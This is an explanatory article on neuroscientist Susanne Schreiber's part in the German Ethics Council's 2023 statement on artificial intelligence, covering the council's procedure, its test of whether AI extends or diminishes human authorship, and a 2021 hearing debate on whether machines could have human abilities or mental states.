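# Susanne Schreiber and the German Ethics Council's 2023 statement on artificial intelligence

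## The German Ethics Council and what its 2023 statement concluded

Susanne Schreiber is a computational neuroscientist at the Humboldt University of Berlin who studies nerve cells and brains using mathematical models and computer simulation. She was one of three vice-chairs of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) on 20 March 2023, when it published "Mensch und Maschine – Herausforderungen durch Künstliche Intelligenz" ("Humans and Machines – Challenges of Artificial Intelligence"), a statement of about 400 pages on the ethics of AI. That day's press release (German Ethics Council, 2023) lists her as a vice-chair but quotes only three of her colleagues, who also presented the statement to journalists.

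### The council and its procedure

The council is an independent body of experts that advises Germany's government and parliament on ethical questions, mainly in the life sciences. Its legal basis is the Ethics Council Act of July 2007, which is available in English translation (German Ethics Council, 2007). The Act provides for 26 members from fields such as science, medicine, theology, philosophy and law, who must together represent a variety of ethical approaches. The president of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, appoints half of them on the Bundestag's proposal and half on the federal government's. Members can serve up to two four-year terms, and they cannot sit in a federal or state parliament or government. They elect their chair and vice-chairs by secret ballot.

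The council sometimes has empty seats. The 2023 press release lists 24 members. The next council had 25 because the Bundestag had rejected the AfD parliamentary group's nominee (German Ethics Council, 2024).

The council can choose its own topics, and the Bundestag or the government can also ask it for a statement (an "Opinion" in the council's English texts). A working group of members, sometimes with outside experts, writes a draft, which the full council then discusses and votes on. According to the council, recommendations need a majority, so no single member's position decides them.

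Section 7(3) of the Act gives members who hold a dissenting view during the drafting the right to express it in the statement itself. Under both an older version of the rules of procedure and the current one (German Ethics Council, 2025), when a statement includes a dissent, members' names normally appear beneath the position each of them chose, and those who abstain are not named. The lack of a printed dissent therefore doesn't prove that every member voted for a text.

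### How the statement came about

In October 2020 Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, asked the council for a multidisciplinary statement on the ethics of the relationship between humans and machines. According to the introduction to the full German text, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), the Bundestag had set up two commissions of inquiry, one on AI and one on vocational training in a digital working world, and Schäuble wanted something more fundamental to complement their work.

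The council had already published two statements on related subjects. Its 2017 statement on big data and health dealt with people's control over their own data, and a statement on robots in care followed in 2019 (the English summary dates it 2020). Work on the AI statement began with a public hearing in February 2021, nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The council published the statement four months after that release.

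Council chair Alena Buyx (2023), in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, told journalists that ChatGPT had brought AI into public debate, but that people had been living with machine-learning algorithms for much longer. Most of the cases in the statement come from that longer history: software that looks for cancer in medical images, tutoring programs, the ranking of posts on social media, and risk scores for offenders. The statement mentions chatbots that write fluent text as one more reason to take up the topic. The council called its account of the technology a snapshot.

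The statement has three parts. The first covers the technology and philosophy of AI, and in it the council denies that machines can reason or act. The second covers four fields, with recommendations for each, and the third describes ten themes common to all four.

### The test: extend or diminish

The council asks whether each use of AI extends or diminishes human authorship and people's scope for action. Authorship (Autorschaft) means being the source of one's own actions and life, and therefore responsible for them.

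The test starts with a task that a person used to do and a machine now does in part or in full. How much the machine takes over matters. A program may do one step of a doctor's work, accompany several steps, or replace the doctor altogether. People still choose to hand the task over, so for the company or public office that makes this choice, the handover is itself an exercise of authorship. The council's main ethical question is how the handover affects the possibilities of other people, especially those the system helps to make decisions about.

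One then has to consider unintended effects too. Gains are easy to see because sellers advertise them, but losses tend to develop gradually. People come to depend on a system and can't easily stop using it. They adapt their behaviour to suit the software. Older ways of doing things disappear, for example when an activity comes to require a smartphone. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computed result more than a human one, can mean that a program meant as an aid in effect determines the decision. The council acknowledges that such slow changes are hard to prove, and says that data can barely support the fear that human thinking will gradually adjust to software.

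An Austrian system shows how the answer can differ from person to person. The employment service's algorithm, AMAS, sorts job-seekers into groups with low, medium or high prospects of finding regular work within a set period, and the help they are offered depends on their group. Staff formally keep the decision, but they must record and justify moving a job-seeker to a different group.

The system can extend what the agency is able to do, since it sorts many cases quickly and by one standard. For caseworkers, a statistical estimate may correct a poor hunch, but disagreeing with it means paperwork, so it is easier to agree. A job-seeker may lose a training course and the conversation in which their own view of their situation would have counted. Drawing on a study from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, the German Ethics Council judged that the system followed the aims of a restrictive fiscal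 policy and directly contradicted those of a welfare service built around individual need.

The test shows who gains and who loses, but it can't by itself determine how large a gain for many would justify a loss for a few. The council adds some limits that don't come from the test. Giving some people more scope must not leave others worse off, especially disadvantaged groups. Under German law, weighing consequences alone can never settle what is lawful, because certain rights of the person hold unconditionally. The council also rules out completely replacing humans in tasks that can only succeed through a meeting between people. Beyond these limits, it leaves the judgement to the particular case, so two people can apply the test in good faith and disagree, as the council's own members did on two points.

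### The four fields

The council's assessment of AI in medicine was fairly favourable. Image recognition can find tumours earlier, which gives doctors and patients more options, and it can relieve staff of monotonous work. But doctors who no longer read the images themselves may lose the ability to do so, a problem known as "deskilling". The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023), the official English summary, recommends that all relevant groups of patients have access to an AI application where careful studies have shown it to be better than conventional treatment. The council held that replacing doctors completely would endanger patients, and it refused to accept staff shortages as a justification. In psychotherapy, apps, many of them free, already offer a kind of therapy with no therapist involved. They may reach people who would otherwise get help late or never, but they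 often lack quality controls, and users may become emotionally attached to them.

The council saw education as growth in the capacity for free and reasoned action, so higher test scores alone would not justify using AI in schools. A program that drills vocabulary takes over a small part of teaching and raises few problems, but programs that take over more need stricter evaluation. The council objected most strongly to software meant to measure pupils' attention and emotions from audio and video recordings of the classroom. It thought this unjustifiable with the technology available in 2023, partly because it doubted that such systems measure what they are supposed to measure. Some members would allow such monitoring in the future if studies showed that it improves learning without unacceptable harm to privacy or autonomy, while others wanted a ban.

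Algorithms have already taken over more in **public communication** than in the other fields. They choose what each social media user sees and help remove unwanted posts. This benefits users, since nobody could sort that much material by hand. But the platforms make their money from advertising, so they profit when people stay longer, and content that stirs strong emotion keeps people there. The council called the data on effects such as filter bubbles unclear and partly contradictory, but argued that the mechanisms deserve attention anyway because democracy depends on the processes they affect. It recommended considering a public European communications platform, perhaps under a foundation independent of the state, with no commercial interest in holding users' attention. In the council's second split, some members wanted to extend the plurality and objectivity rules of existing media law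 to news services on social media, to the extent that these resemble traditional media.

In **public administration**, people often can't opt out of the systems that judge them. Offices use software to estimate whether a child is at risk or whether an offender on probation is dangerous, and police forces use it to forecast crimes. The council accepted that such tools can give professionals a firmer basis for their intuitions. To counter automation bias, it suggested examining whether to reverse the usual duty to give reasons, so that officials would have to justify following the computer's recommendation and not only departing from it. This would reverse the Austrian arrangement. It is probably the most inventive of the four recommendations described here, because it changes officials' incentives instead of relying on telling them to stay alert.

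### The ten cross-cutting themes

The last part of the statement covers themes that recur across the fields. The first four relate closely to the test: who gains and who loses scope for action, how far to rely on knowledge and predictions that AI produces, what happens to individuals when software sorts them into statistical groups, and which human skills decline. The next two concern data. One is protecting privacy against surveillance, including the "chilling effect" by which people behave differently once they feel watched. The other is using data for the common good, which the council thought an overly strict reading of data protection law can obstruct. The remaining themes are society's dependence on digital infrastructure, the difficulty of reversing early technical choices or preventing misuse, discrimination, and transparency, control and responsibility.

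### Predictions about individuals

At the press conference, Judith Simon, who led the working group, gave an example about statistical groups that best shows how the council reasons. She asked the audience to imagine software that estimates a person has a 99% chance of offending. Even then, she said, we can never know whether the person in front of us is in the 1% who won't offend.

The percentage describes a group. If 99 of 100 people with the same risk profile will offend again, an authority that treats all 100 as future offenders will be right about 99 of them and completely wrong about one. The score can't identify that person, because all 100 have the same profile and therefore the same score. With 10,000 such people, the authority would misjudge 100. More data might divide the group more finely, but some error will remain as long as the prediction is a probability. The full text applies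 the same reasoning to pupils whose profile suggests that they will leave school without a qualification.

A judge or probation officer who works without software doesn't know who the exception is either, and may well be wrong more often than once in a hundred. The council grants that people make mistakes too, but argues that a fault in software is repeated wherever the software runs, so one error can affect a great many people. That is a good reason for caution about software, but neither it nor Simon's example shows that unaided human judgement is more accurate. The example does support a claim about how to treat people. The council says a person must be able to insist on being considered as an individual, against what it calls "statistical collectivism".

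Another difficulty is that a prediction about a person can change the behaviour it was supposed to predict, because people respond to how others classify them. The council takes this point from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who called it the "looping effect".

The council concluded that predictions can help authorities under favourable conditions, provided that someone checks them against other evidence. It did not consider them a suitable basis for a final decision about a person, and held that authorities must still assess individual cases. Likewise, in medicine, a patient's membership of a statistical group may be a good clue to the diagnosis but must never be the only ground for treatment. When a decision seriously affects someone's life, that person should have access to the grounds for it, and a human being at the end of the technical process must have the power to decide and the duty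 to answer for the decision.

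## Schreiber's part in preparing, presenting and explaining the statement

Schreiber belonged to the working group that drafted the statement. She did not lead the group and was not among the three members who presented the statement to the press. Because the group met in private, nobody outside the council can say which passages she wrote or changed.

### Her field and her election in 2020

Schreiber came to the council from biophysics. Her profile on the council's website, *Susanne Schreiber*, outlines her career. She studied at the Humboldt University from 1995 to 2000, with a research stay in Cambridge, and then spent a year as a fellow at the Salk Institute in California. She completed a doctorate in theoretical biophysics in 2004 and worked at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, until 2008. She then led a research group at the Humboldt University, where she has been professor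 of theoretical neurophysiology since 2015. She has also chaired the Bernstein Network, an association of computational neuroscientists.

The six papers on her profile are about living nerve cells. One proposes that clusters of ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave a cell, could support short-term memory. Another is about how a sensory cell in grasshoppers compensates for changes in temperature. None is about AI, though her field is related to it. The artificial neural networks in many AI programs are loosely modelled on networks in the brain, as the Deutscher Ethikrat notes in the statement. A computational neuroscientist builds a model to explain a cell or a brain, while an AI developer wants a network that does a job well, whether or not any brain works that way.

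The council elected its new leadership on 28 May 2020, at the first plenary session of its new term. According to its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2020*, members chose the medical ethicist Alena Buyx as chair and the lawyer Volker Lipp, the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and Schreiber as vice-chairs. They probably did not have an AI statement in mind, since Schäuble did not ask for one until October. Two weeks before the election, the Bernstein Network (2020) reported that the council was considering immunity certificates for COVID-19 at the health minister's request.

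Each member of the German Ethics Council wrote a short self-introduction for the 2020 edition of its publication *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor* ("The German Ethics Council introduces itself"). Schreiber wrote that good solutions require an unprejudiced look at the facts and a weighing of pros and cons. She valued debate that tolerates conflicting positions, and described herself as moving between the life sciences and mathematics. She did not mention AI, though Judith Simon, who would lead the working group, named it as one of her own subjects.

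Schreiber's council profile lists "Chances and risks of artificial intelligence" as one of her four areas of focus, alongside neuroscience, mathematical modelling in the life sciences, and the use of data in medical research for the good of patients. So she worked on AI for the council, but the profile doesn't indicate what she thinks about it.

### In the working group

The council set up its "Mensch und Maschine" working group in response to Schäuble's request. The Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2021* (2022) lists Simon as spokesperson, Nida-Rümelin as her deputy and Schreiber as one of fourteen other members. Schreiber is also listed in the *Jahresbericht 2022* and the *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024), so she was a member by 2021 at the latest and remained one until the statement came out.

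In 2021 the group included 15 of the council's 24 members, so membership alone does not mean that Schreiber had a special role. The group's sixteenth member was the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann, who left the council in February 2021 but stayed in the group as an outside member. The membership lists changed little after that. Helmut Frister, a professor of criminal law, appears only in 2022, and the nursing scientist Annette Riedel only in 2023.

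Most of the members in 2021 came from the humanities and law:

- **Philosophy and medical ethics:** Simon, Nida-Rümelin, Gethmann and Buyx
- **Theology:** Petra Bahr, Franz-Josef Bormann, Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt, Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl and Muna Tatari
- **Law:** Steffen Augsberg and Frauke Rostalski
- **Natural sciences and technology assessment:** Schreiber, the biotechnologist Hans-Ulrich Demuth, the systems biologist Ursula Klingmüller, Sigrid Graumann, who is both a biologist and a philosopher, and Armin Grunwald, who studies the consequences of new technologies

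None of them was a computer scientist. Aldo Faisal, who joined in 2024, introduced himself in that year's edition of *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor* as the first computer scientist and engineer appointed to the council.

The group therefore drew on technical knowledge from outside experts, whom the Deutscher Ethikrat thanks at the front of the statement. Ulrike von Luxburg, Matthias Bethge, Tanja Schultz and Stefan Remy answered questions at the 2021 hearing. At a second hearing, closed to the public, Inge Molenaar and Ute Schmid advised on AI in schools. Matthias May explained the use of algorithms in medical diagnosis. Schmid also helped with passages on computer science, and Wolfgang Schulz and Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann helped with legal passages.

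Colleagues may also have turned to Schreiber on technical points, since she works with mathematical models every day. But the acknowledgements don't list what each member contributed, and no other published source credits her with a particular chapter. The 2021 and 2022 membership lists also omit at least one contributor, Andreas Kruse, whom the council thanks for working on the statement until he left in March 2022.

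The group began with four sets of questions, which the Deutscher Ethikrat published in its report on the year 2021. The first set concerned the ethically important differences between humans and machines, given what each is made of and how each functions. The second concerned what they have in common, where they connect, and how that affects the way people see themselves. The third concerned the values and social visions behind the relationship. The fourth concerned the part that ideas such as intelligence, reason, autonomy and responsibility play in developing and judging machines that act partly on their own.

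A neuroscientist can speak to the differences in material and function, and at the 2021 hearing Schreiber raised the closely related question of whether a machine could have human abilities. The hearing was the working group's own event, and Buyx thanked Simon in her opening remarks for preparing and designing it (transcript, Deutscher Ethikrat, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen*, 2021).

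In 2021 and 2022, alongside her work on AI, Schreiber also belonged to the group on ethical questions of pandemics. The council's working groups together met more than 40 times in each of those years, but the annual reports do not give figures for individual groups or record attendance. The AI statement took longer than planned. In its annual report for 2021, the council expected to finish it in the second half of 2022.

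Schreiber's share in the drafting is hard to trace. Working group meetings are not public under the council's rules of procedure, which the Deutscher Ethikrat reprints in its annual report. The Ethics Council Act binds members to secrecy about closed deliberations, so they cannot freely say afterwards who argued for what. The council's office also has staff who do research and write contributions to publications, so even a passage close to Schreiber's field may have come from them rather than from her or another member.

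The statement's table of contents lists no dissenting opinion, but this shows very little about Schreiber's own view. She may have agreed with every chapter, or accepted some of them for the sake of a common text. A member can support the recommendations while disagreeing with a philosophical argument.

### The press conference of 20 March 2023

Buyx, Nida-Rümelin and Simon presented the statement at the building of the Federal Press Conference in Berlin. Buyx opened with the overall result and later spoke about medicine. Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher, covered the philosophical foundations, schools and public communication. His part included the question Schreiber had raised two years earlier. Simon explained how people and technology affect each other, then covered public administration and the ten cross-cutting themes.

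The choice of speakers matches the offices they held. Buyx was chair, and under the rules of procedure the chair represents the council externally. Vice-chairs stand in when the chair is unavailable, and the chair can delegate individual tasks to them if the council agrees. Simon and Nida-Rümelin led the working group. Nida-Rümelin was also a vice-chair, but the other two vice-chairs, Schreiber and Lipp, did not present the statement. Schreiber's absence from the platform is therefore no sign of disagreement or lack of interest.

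The Deutscher Ethikrat (2023) quoted only the same three people in its press release. The published speeches are prepared texts, which the council corrected a week later. They don't include the journalists' questions or the answers, and they cannot show whether Schreiber was in the room or spoke to reporters afterwards.

### Events and interviews after publication

Schreiber helped to plan three public events on related subjects in 2023. The Deutscher Ethikrat's annual report for that year lists her in the planning groups, but this does not mean that she spoke at the events.

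The first of these events, a forum on using patients' data, took place on 22 March, two days after the statement appeared. The council wanted to contribute to the debate on a planned European health data space and a German law on health data. The topic was close to one of the interests on Schreiber's profile. Klingmüller and Lipp led the planning of the forum.

In November the council held its autumn conference in Erfurt on the "metaverse", the blending of real and digital worlds. The discussion centred on AI, and visitors could try out 15 practical examples. Schreiber was one of the five members of the conference's planning group, which Bahr and Mark Schweda led.

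The December event, an online discussion called "KI im Klassenzimmer" ("AI in the classroom"), had the most direct link to the statement. More than 1,000 people watched three experts discuss ChatGPT and similar programs. The event brought one of the statement's four fields to a wider public, and Schreiber and Simon were two of the six members who planned it. This is the clearest evidence that Schreiber took part in such public work after the statement was published.

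A brief web search found no interview, talk or podcast in which Schreiber explains the statement, though one may well exist in a newspaper or radio archive. Simon continued to speak about AI in public. Sommer interviewed her for a magazine on digital higher education about exams, the ethical problems of AI and the danger of universities thinking only of efficiency (*Denken bleibt Pflicht*, 2025). The magazine introduced Simon as a vice-chair of the council and the working group's former spokesperson.

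### Her second term and the hearings on neurotechnology

Three of the council's four leaders, Buyx, Lipp and Nida-Rümelin, left in spring 2024, and only Schreiber continued. On 22 October, Lammers (2024) announced Schreiber's second term on the Bernstein Network's website in *Susanne Schreiber reappointed to the German Ethics Council*.

The new council first met on 14 November 2024, with Frister as chair. Its members again chose Schreiber as a vice-chair, this time alongside Simon and the physician Eva Winkler. The two-term limit also applies to the leadership, so this is her last term as a member and as a vice-chair.

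For the new council's brochure, Schreiber used practically the same self-introduction as in 2020. ChatGPT and the council's own statement had appeared in between, but her text still didn't mention AI. Simon revised hers to begin with ChatGPT. Little can be inferred from a few reused sentences, especially as Schreiber's profile does list AI, and her two self-introductions don't show her opinion of the statement.

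The council then turned to neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or influence activity in the nervous system. On 18 September 2025 it held a public hearing on trends in this field, which is much closer to her own research. The Deutscher Ethikrat (2025) listed brain implants, mind-reading and brain-controlled games among the topics in its announcement. Experts were to say whether such devices can read thoughts or even influence them. The press release quotes Frister and Faisal, who moderated the hearing, and names Schreiber only as vice-chair.

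A second hearing, on ethics, law and society, followed on 19 March 2026. According to the transcript, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Neue Neurotechnologien* (2026), Frister opened it by linking the rapid development of neurotechnology to AI in particular. Beforehand the Deutscher Ethikrat had asked who is responsible when a device coupled to the brain influences what a person does, possibly without that person noticing. The 2023 statement had dealt mainly with responsibility when people hand tasks to machines outside their bodies. A device that acts on the brain raises a harder problem, because it may alter the decisions the person is supposed to answer for. Any remarks Schreiber made about this at the second hearing would be in the published transcript.

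## Could a machine have human abilities? Schreiber's question and the council's answer

At the council's public hearing on 25 February 2021, Schreiber asked whether anything in principle rules out "strong AI". The neurobiologist she asked thought strong AI was possible. Two years later, at the press conference on the statement, Buyx said the council's answer was "no". The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because "strong AI" can mean either a machine that can do whatever humans can do or one that really has mental states such as understanding and intention.

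### Schreiber's question to Stefan Remy

The four researchers the council questioned at the hearing knew beforehand that it was interested in strong AI. Buyx had already asked one of them, the computer scientist Tanja Schultz, whether strong AI was a matter of technical feasibility or impossible in principle. Schreiber returned to the question after a talk by Stefan Remy, who directs the Leibniz Institute for Neurobiology in Magdeburg.

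According to the transcript published by the Deutscher Ethikrat, Schreiber began by saying that nobody knows whether or when strong AI will come. She then asked Remy to suppose that scientists knew the brain exactly and could rebuild it in a computer program. She asked whether the program could reproduce human abilities, or whether he would say that this was impossible even if it included the neuromodulators and the "cell-intrinsic processes".

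Neuromodulators are chemical messengers, such as dopamine and serotonin, that change how whole groups of nerve cells respond to signals. Cell-intrinsic processes occur within a single nerve cell and affect how it responds to the signals it receives. Schreiber has studied one example, the opening and closing of ion channels. Most AI software includes neither neuromodulators nor cell-intrinsic processes. The artificial "nerve cells" described in the German Ethics Council's statement are computing units with adjustable weights and a threshold, so Schreiber was asking about a very different program from those that companies sell as AI.

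Schreiber asked her question on the assumption that scientists know everything about the brain, which removes the practical obstacles. Someone who answers no therefore can't point to gaps in that knowledge and has to name something that a complete copy would still lack. Schreiber didn't give her own answer, and the transcript records no other contribution from her.

Remy replied that neuroscience has only begun to understand the brain. In his talk he had shown a large blue circle for what researchers would need to know to read and alter memories, and a small white dot for what they know now. He told Schreiber that the dot should have been much smaller. He still believed that researchers could build models that match brain activity one to one. In his view, copying a brain would not be enough, because the program would also need to develop as a human does, with the sensory input and teaching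 that a person receives. He was convinced that strong AI could result. He did not think the question was urgent, because he couldn't imagine this happening quickly.

Remy builds software models of single nerve cells and adjusts them against experiments until they barely differ in function from real cells. He later explained that if researchers can do this for one cell, they can connect many such models, add sensory input, and end up with a brain that works on the same principles as a biological one. The argument is attractive because no step requires a new kind of ingredient.

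Its weak point is scale. The best recording systems Remy described can follow up to 10,000 nerve cells at once, while the human brain has 86 billion. Small errors in each modelled cell could also add up. The council member Hans-Ulrich Demuth, a biotechnologist, doubted that a computer could simulate the vast number of molecules that keep the brain both stable and adaptable. Remy called this complexity overwhelming, but said it didn't make a simulation impossible, because a model needs only the parts essential to its function. Nobody yet knows which parts those are, and Remy had said that hypotheses become harder to test as a model grows. These are good reasons to expect a long wait, but Schreiber had asked what would eventually be possible.

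### Abilities or mental states?

In the discussion that followed, Nida-Rümelin complained that the disciplines use "strong AI" in confusingly different ways, so the council could learn little from a bare yes or no. He distinguished the claim that software literally recognises things, has feelings and empathises from the claim that developers can combine more and more functions until a system simulates nearly everything a human does. He shared Remy and Schultz's optimism about simulation but thought it answered a different question.

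Schultz's optimism came from her work on speech recognition. She said something must be wrong with current learning methods, since Google trained its system on 100,000 hours of speech, about as much as a person hears by age 20. But newer methods need less data and carry knowledge from one field to another, as people do. She believed, and sometimes feared, that strong AI was possible, and said that scientists on average expected it in 20 to 40 years.

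Responding to Nida-Rümelin's distinction, Schreiber suggested that developers could train a system to make its users feel as comfortable as possible, and asked whether that wouldn't be close to empathy. Nida-Rümelin replied that this might only simulate empathy, in which case it would not be empathy. Schultz agreed.

Judith Simon then asked all four researchers whether a perfect simulation would still differ from the real thing. Remy said his simulated brain would work like a biological one but would still be a simulation. His "yes" to Schreiber therefore doesn't commit him to saying the program would feel or understand anything. Schreiber had asked about abilities and hadn't mentioned feelings or consciousness.

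Judith Simon then asked all four researchers whether a perfect simulation would still differ from the real thing. Remy said his simulated brain would work like a biological one but would still be a simulation. So his "yes" to Schreiber doesn't commit him to thinking that the program would feel or understand anything. Schreiber had asked about abilities and hadn't mentioned feelings or consciousness.

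### Is a system that solves problems intelligent?

The two researchers from Tübingen disagreed about intelligence. Matthias Bethge, who works across neuroscience and AI, described it as the ability to deal with new situations on the basis of past experience, which requires an agent to process information and build a model of the world. His definition did not require consciousness. In his view, an agent that produces new and useful things is creative whether or not it is conscious, and an agent could learn even ethics without consciousness. He saw large practical differences between human and machine creativity in 2021, but no difference in principle.

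The great advantage of this view is that researchers can test it by giving a system an unfamiliar problem and seeing what it does. They have no comparable test for consciousness. The theologian Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt, a council member, objected that judgement needs the experience of difference, which an algorithm lacks. Bethge answered that a system with a model of the world and of its own actions can evaluate its options, as a chess program does. That explains how a system can choose, but not why the choice would matter to it, which may have been Gräb-Schmidt's point.

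Von Luxburg said she saw no intelligence in current AI. Her example was a program that detects skin cancer. The developers give it images that doctors have labelled, and the algorithm searches a large set of mathematical functions for one that sorts these images well. Systems that compose music or play Go do the same kind of thing. In her view, human experts credit a Go program with intelligence because its brilliant moves astonish them, not because of how the program works.

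This is a useful warning against judging a system by how impressive it looks. It is less convincing as proof that no intelligence is present, since intelligence doesn't appear in a low-level description of the brain either. The Deutscher Ethikrat explains in the statement that brains learn by strengthening and weakening the connections between nerve cells. Anyone who denies that a machine is intelligent because it only searches for a function has to explain why a person whose brain only adjusts its connections can be intelligent. Von Luxburg presented her view as a personal opinion of current systems, and said that she didn't know whether AI would one day be something other than an algorithm that carries out a task.

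### The council's argument

The council followed Nida-Rümelin's distinction. According to the statement's English summary, it calls AI "narrow" if it simulates human abilities in one domain and "broad" if it does so across many. Narrow and broad AI differ in degree. "Strong" AI would go beyond even a perfect simulation of human thinking, because it would have mental states, insight and emotions. On this definition, a machine without these could do everything a human can and still be broad AI.

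The argument against strong AI is in the statement's third chapter. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The word "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence" is best read as a metaphor. Nobody can observe intelligence directly even in people, so psychologists infer it from behaviour, for example in tests.
2. Intelligence is necessary for reason but not sufficient. Reason also involves finding one's way in the world, taking responsibility for one's actions and giving one's life a coherent shape.
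3. Theoretical reason aims at knowledge. AI systems have something in common with it, since they learn, follow rules and draw conclusions. But existing systems lack understanding, intention and any reference to a reality beyond language, so they can't replace human judgement.
4. Practical reason aims at responsible action over a whole life, and demands even more. The council lists eight abilities, which include empathy, weighing conflicting values, justifying moral judgements and controlling one's impulses.
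5. These abilities depend on one another and belong to human nature, in which body and soul form a unity. They also develop within a society and a culture. Human reason is therefore always "embodied reason".
6. An action is something that a person does with purpose, intention and control. Machines have no intentions of their own, so they don't act in this sense.
7. Machines therefore can't bear moral or legal responsibility for what they bring about.

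The council chose its language to reflect this view. In a footnote to the full text, it warns that when it writes that an algorithm "searches" for something, this is only a manner of speaking. The German text also capitalises the adjective in "Künstliche Intelligenz". Nida-Rümelin explained at the press conference that the council was using the term purely as a proper name.

The argument about responsibility has a practical purpose, because if a hospital or public office could say that its software had made a decision, nobody might have to answer for it. Nida-Rümelin told journalists that people can neither hand their responsibility to machines nor share it with them. This conclusion depends only on the claim that current machines have no intentions, so it would hold for them even if some future machine had a mind.

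### From the argument to "no"

At the press conference, Buyx asked whether there can be a strong, independent machine intelligence equal to that of humans, and whether present or future machines can act intentionally in the full sense. She said the short answer was "no" and left the longer one to Nida-Rümelin.

The English summary is more cautious. In it, the German Ethics Council says that AI systems "to date, at least" lack the understanding that judgement needs. It says that whether machines will be able to simulate the parts of practical reason is fiercely debated. It also says that even a perfect simulation "would not guarantee" mental states, which is weaker than saying that a simulation could never have them.

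A journalist could also easily have mistaken Buyx's answer for a forecast that machines would never match human performance, because an intelligence "equal to that of humans" sounds like one that performs as well as humans do. The council's definition of strong AI doesn't support such a forecast, and Nida-Rümelin had said at the hearing that software might one day simulate nearly everything.

Only the claims about intention and embodiment could support a "no" that covers future machines, since the other points concern what AI systems lack at present. The claim about intention has a gap. In the summary, the council first says that it would be paradoxical to speak of machines acting, "assuming" that they have no intentions. Two paragraphs later it says outright that machines don't change the world intentionally. That is reasonable to say about a risk score or a tutoring program, but whether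 a future machine could have intentions is the question in dispute.

At the press conference, Nida-Rümelin gave a reason of his own, which he took from a passage by Ludwig Wittgenstein. An intention is about something, such as the letter someone intends to write. Wittgenstein argued that whatever we observe from outside is complete in itself and isn't about anything, so no observable process in a machine could be an intention. But the same seems to be true of nerve cells. A researcher who watches them fire sees electrical and chemical events, none of which looks like an intention, yet we still believe that people have intentions. The passage therefore shows at most that outside observation can't reveal an intention, and that applies to brains as well as machines.

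### Would a perfect simulation of a mind be a mind?

Much of the dispute is about whether simulating a mental state produces a real one. A program that simulates adding two numbers really adds them, but a program that simulates a rainstorm makes nothing wet. Nida-Rümelin thought that real empathy may be absent however good the imitation, while Bethge thought that a system that does the right information processing is intelligent. Both could be right, because Nida-Rümelin was speaking about feeling and Bethge about solving problems.

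Nida-Rümelin argued mainly against behaviourism, the view that talk about the mind should refer only to behaviour that others can observe. His first example was a perfectly disciplined Spartan, who might be in pain without showing it. His second was a population of viruses, which responds cleverly to threats although no intelligent being is involved. Bethge objected that a virus builds no inner model of the world with which to plan, but the two examples still work well against behaviourism because they show that behaviour and mental states can occur without each other.

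Nida-Rümelin's points about Spartans and viruses have much less force against the program in Schreiber's question, which would reproduce the brain's inner workings as well as its outward behaviour. Someone who accepts them all can still think that such a copy would have a mind. The council's summary deals mainly with a humanoid robot that imitates human thinking, movement and expression, which is an easier case for the council's position.

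Bethge also asked how Nida-Rümelin could know whether Bethge himself felt anything or merely behaved as if he did. Nida-Rümelin admitted that access to other minds is a problem, but said science would be impossible if researchers didn't credit each other with beliefs and expectations. This is a good defence of what we assume about other people, but it gives no rule for deciding who or what else deserves the same assumption.

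Carl Friedrich Gethmann, a philosopher in the working group, rejected behaviourism as Nida-Rümelin did, but he questioned whether mental terms had to refer to something so real and separate. Many people picture thinking as happening backstage, with speech as the performance. Gethmann wanted to drop this picture and understand thinking through language, which people acquire as they become individuals. If he is right, it may be better to ask whether a machine has mastered language in the way people have than whether it has "real" thoughts behind its words.

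Gethmann was not enthusiastic about AI, however. He had argued earlier in the hearing that we know copper conducts electricity because we have a theory that goes beyond the cases we have observed. A system that produces no theories, he said, can't give us this kind of knowledge. His condition concerns what a system can do, so a future system could in principle meet it.

### Does reason need a living body?

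The council can use its point about embodiment to answer Schreiber's question directly. A copied brain would lack a body, and the council holds that the body is part of what makes human reason possible. This view has some merit, since people learn empathy and self-control as creatures who get hungry, feel pain and depend on others. A program has no such needs unless its developers build in something similar, and even then it might represent hunger without being hungry.

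Human reason is embodied, but that doesn't prove that all reason must be. The council would also have to show that its eight abilities can't exist without a living body, and the summary gives no separate argument for this. It mentions research on how the body and the environment contribute to intelligence, but it says this research draws on robotics as well as philosophy and psychology, and robots have bodies that aren't alive.

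Remy's proposal is also partly compatible with the council's position. He wanted to simulate human development, including sensory input, and did not expect a disembodied copy of an adult brain to be enough. The remaining dispute is whether the body must be alive or could be simulated or mechanical. No experiment described at the hearing could decide this.

### What later progress bears on

AI has advanced a great deal since the council finished its work. In a flyer on the statement, the council called ChatGPT's texts partly impressive and partly absurd, and said its poetry could be better. By late 2026, AI systems were doing work in software and mathematics that had previously needed human experts. This progress makes it more plausible that machines could match human abilities in general. It is also relevant to some of the eight parts of practical reason, such as giving reasons for a judgement,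 because people can check how well a system does them.

Better performance is much weaker evidence about whether a machine can have mental states. Nida-Rümelin had already allowed that software might simulate nearly everything, so better performance alone would not have changed his mind. But someone who shares Bethge's view of intelligence should count it as direct evidence that machines are becoming more intelligent.

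AI developers haven't made their progress by copying brains in detail, so it isn't progress towards the program that Schreiber described either. Brain research has moved in that direction, but more slowly. In April 2025 the MICrONS project, a large American research programme, published a wiring map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and roughly half a billion connections. A wiring map shows which cells connect to which, but it doesn't by itself show what the neuromodulators are doing or what happens inside each cell, and Schreiber had included both in her question.
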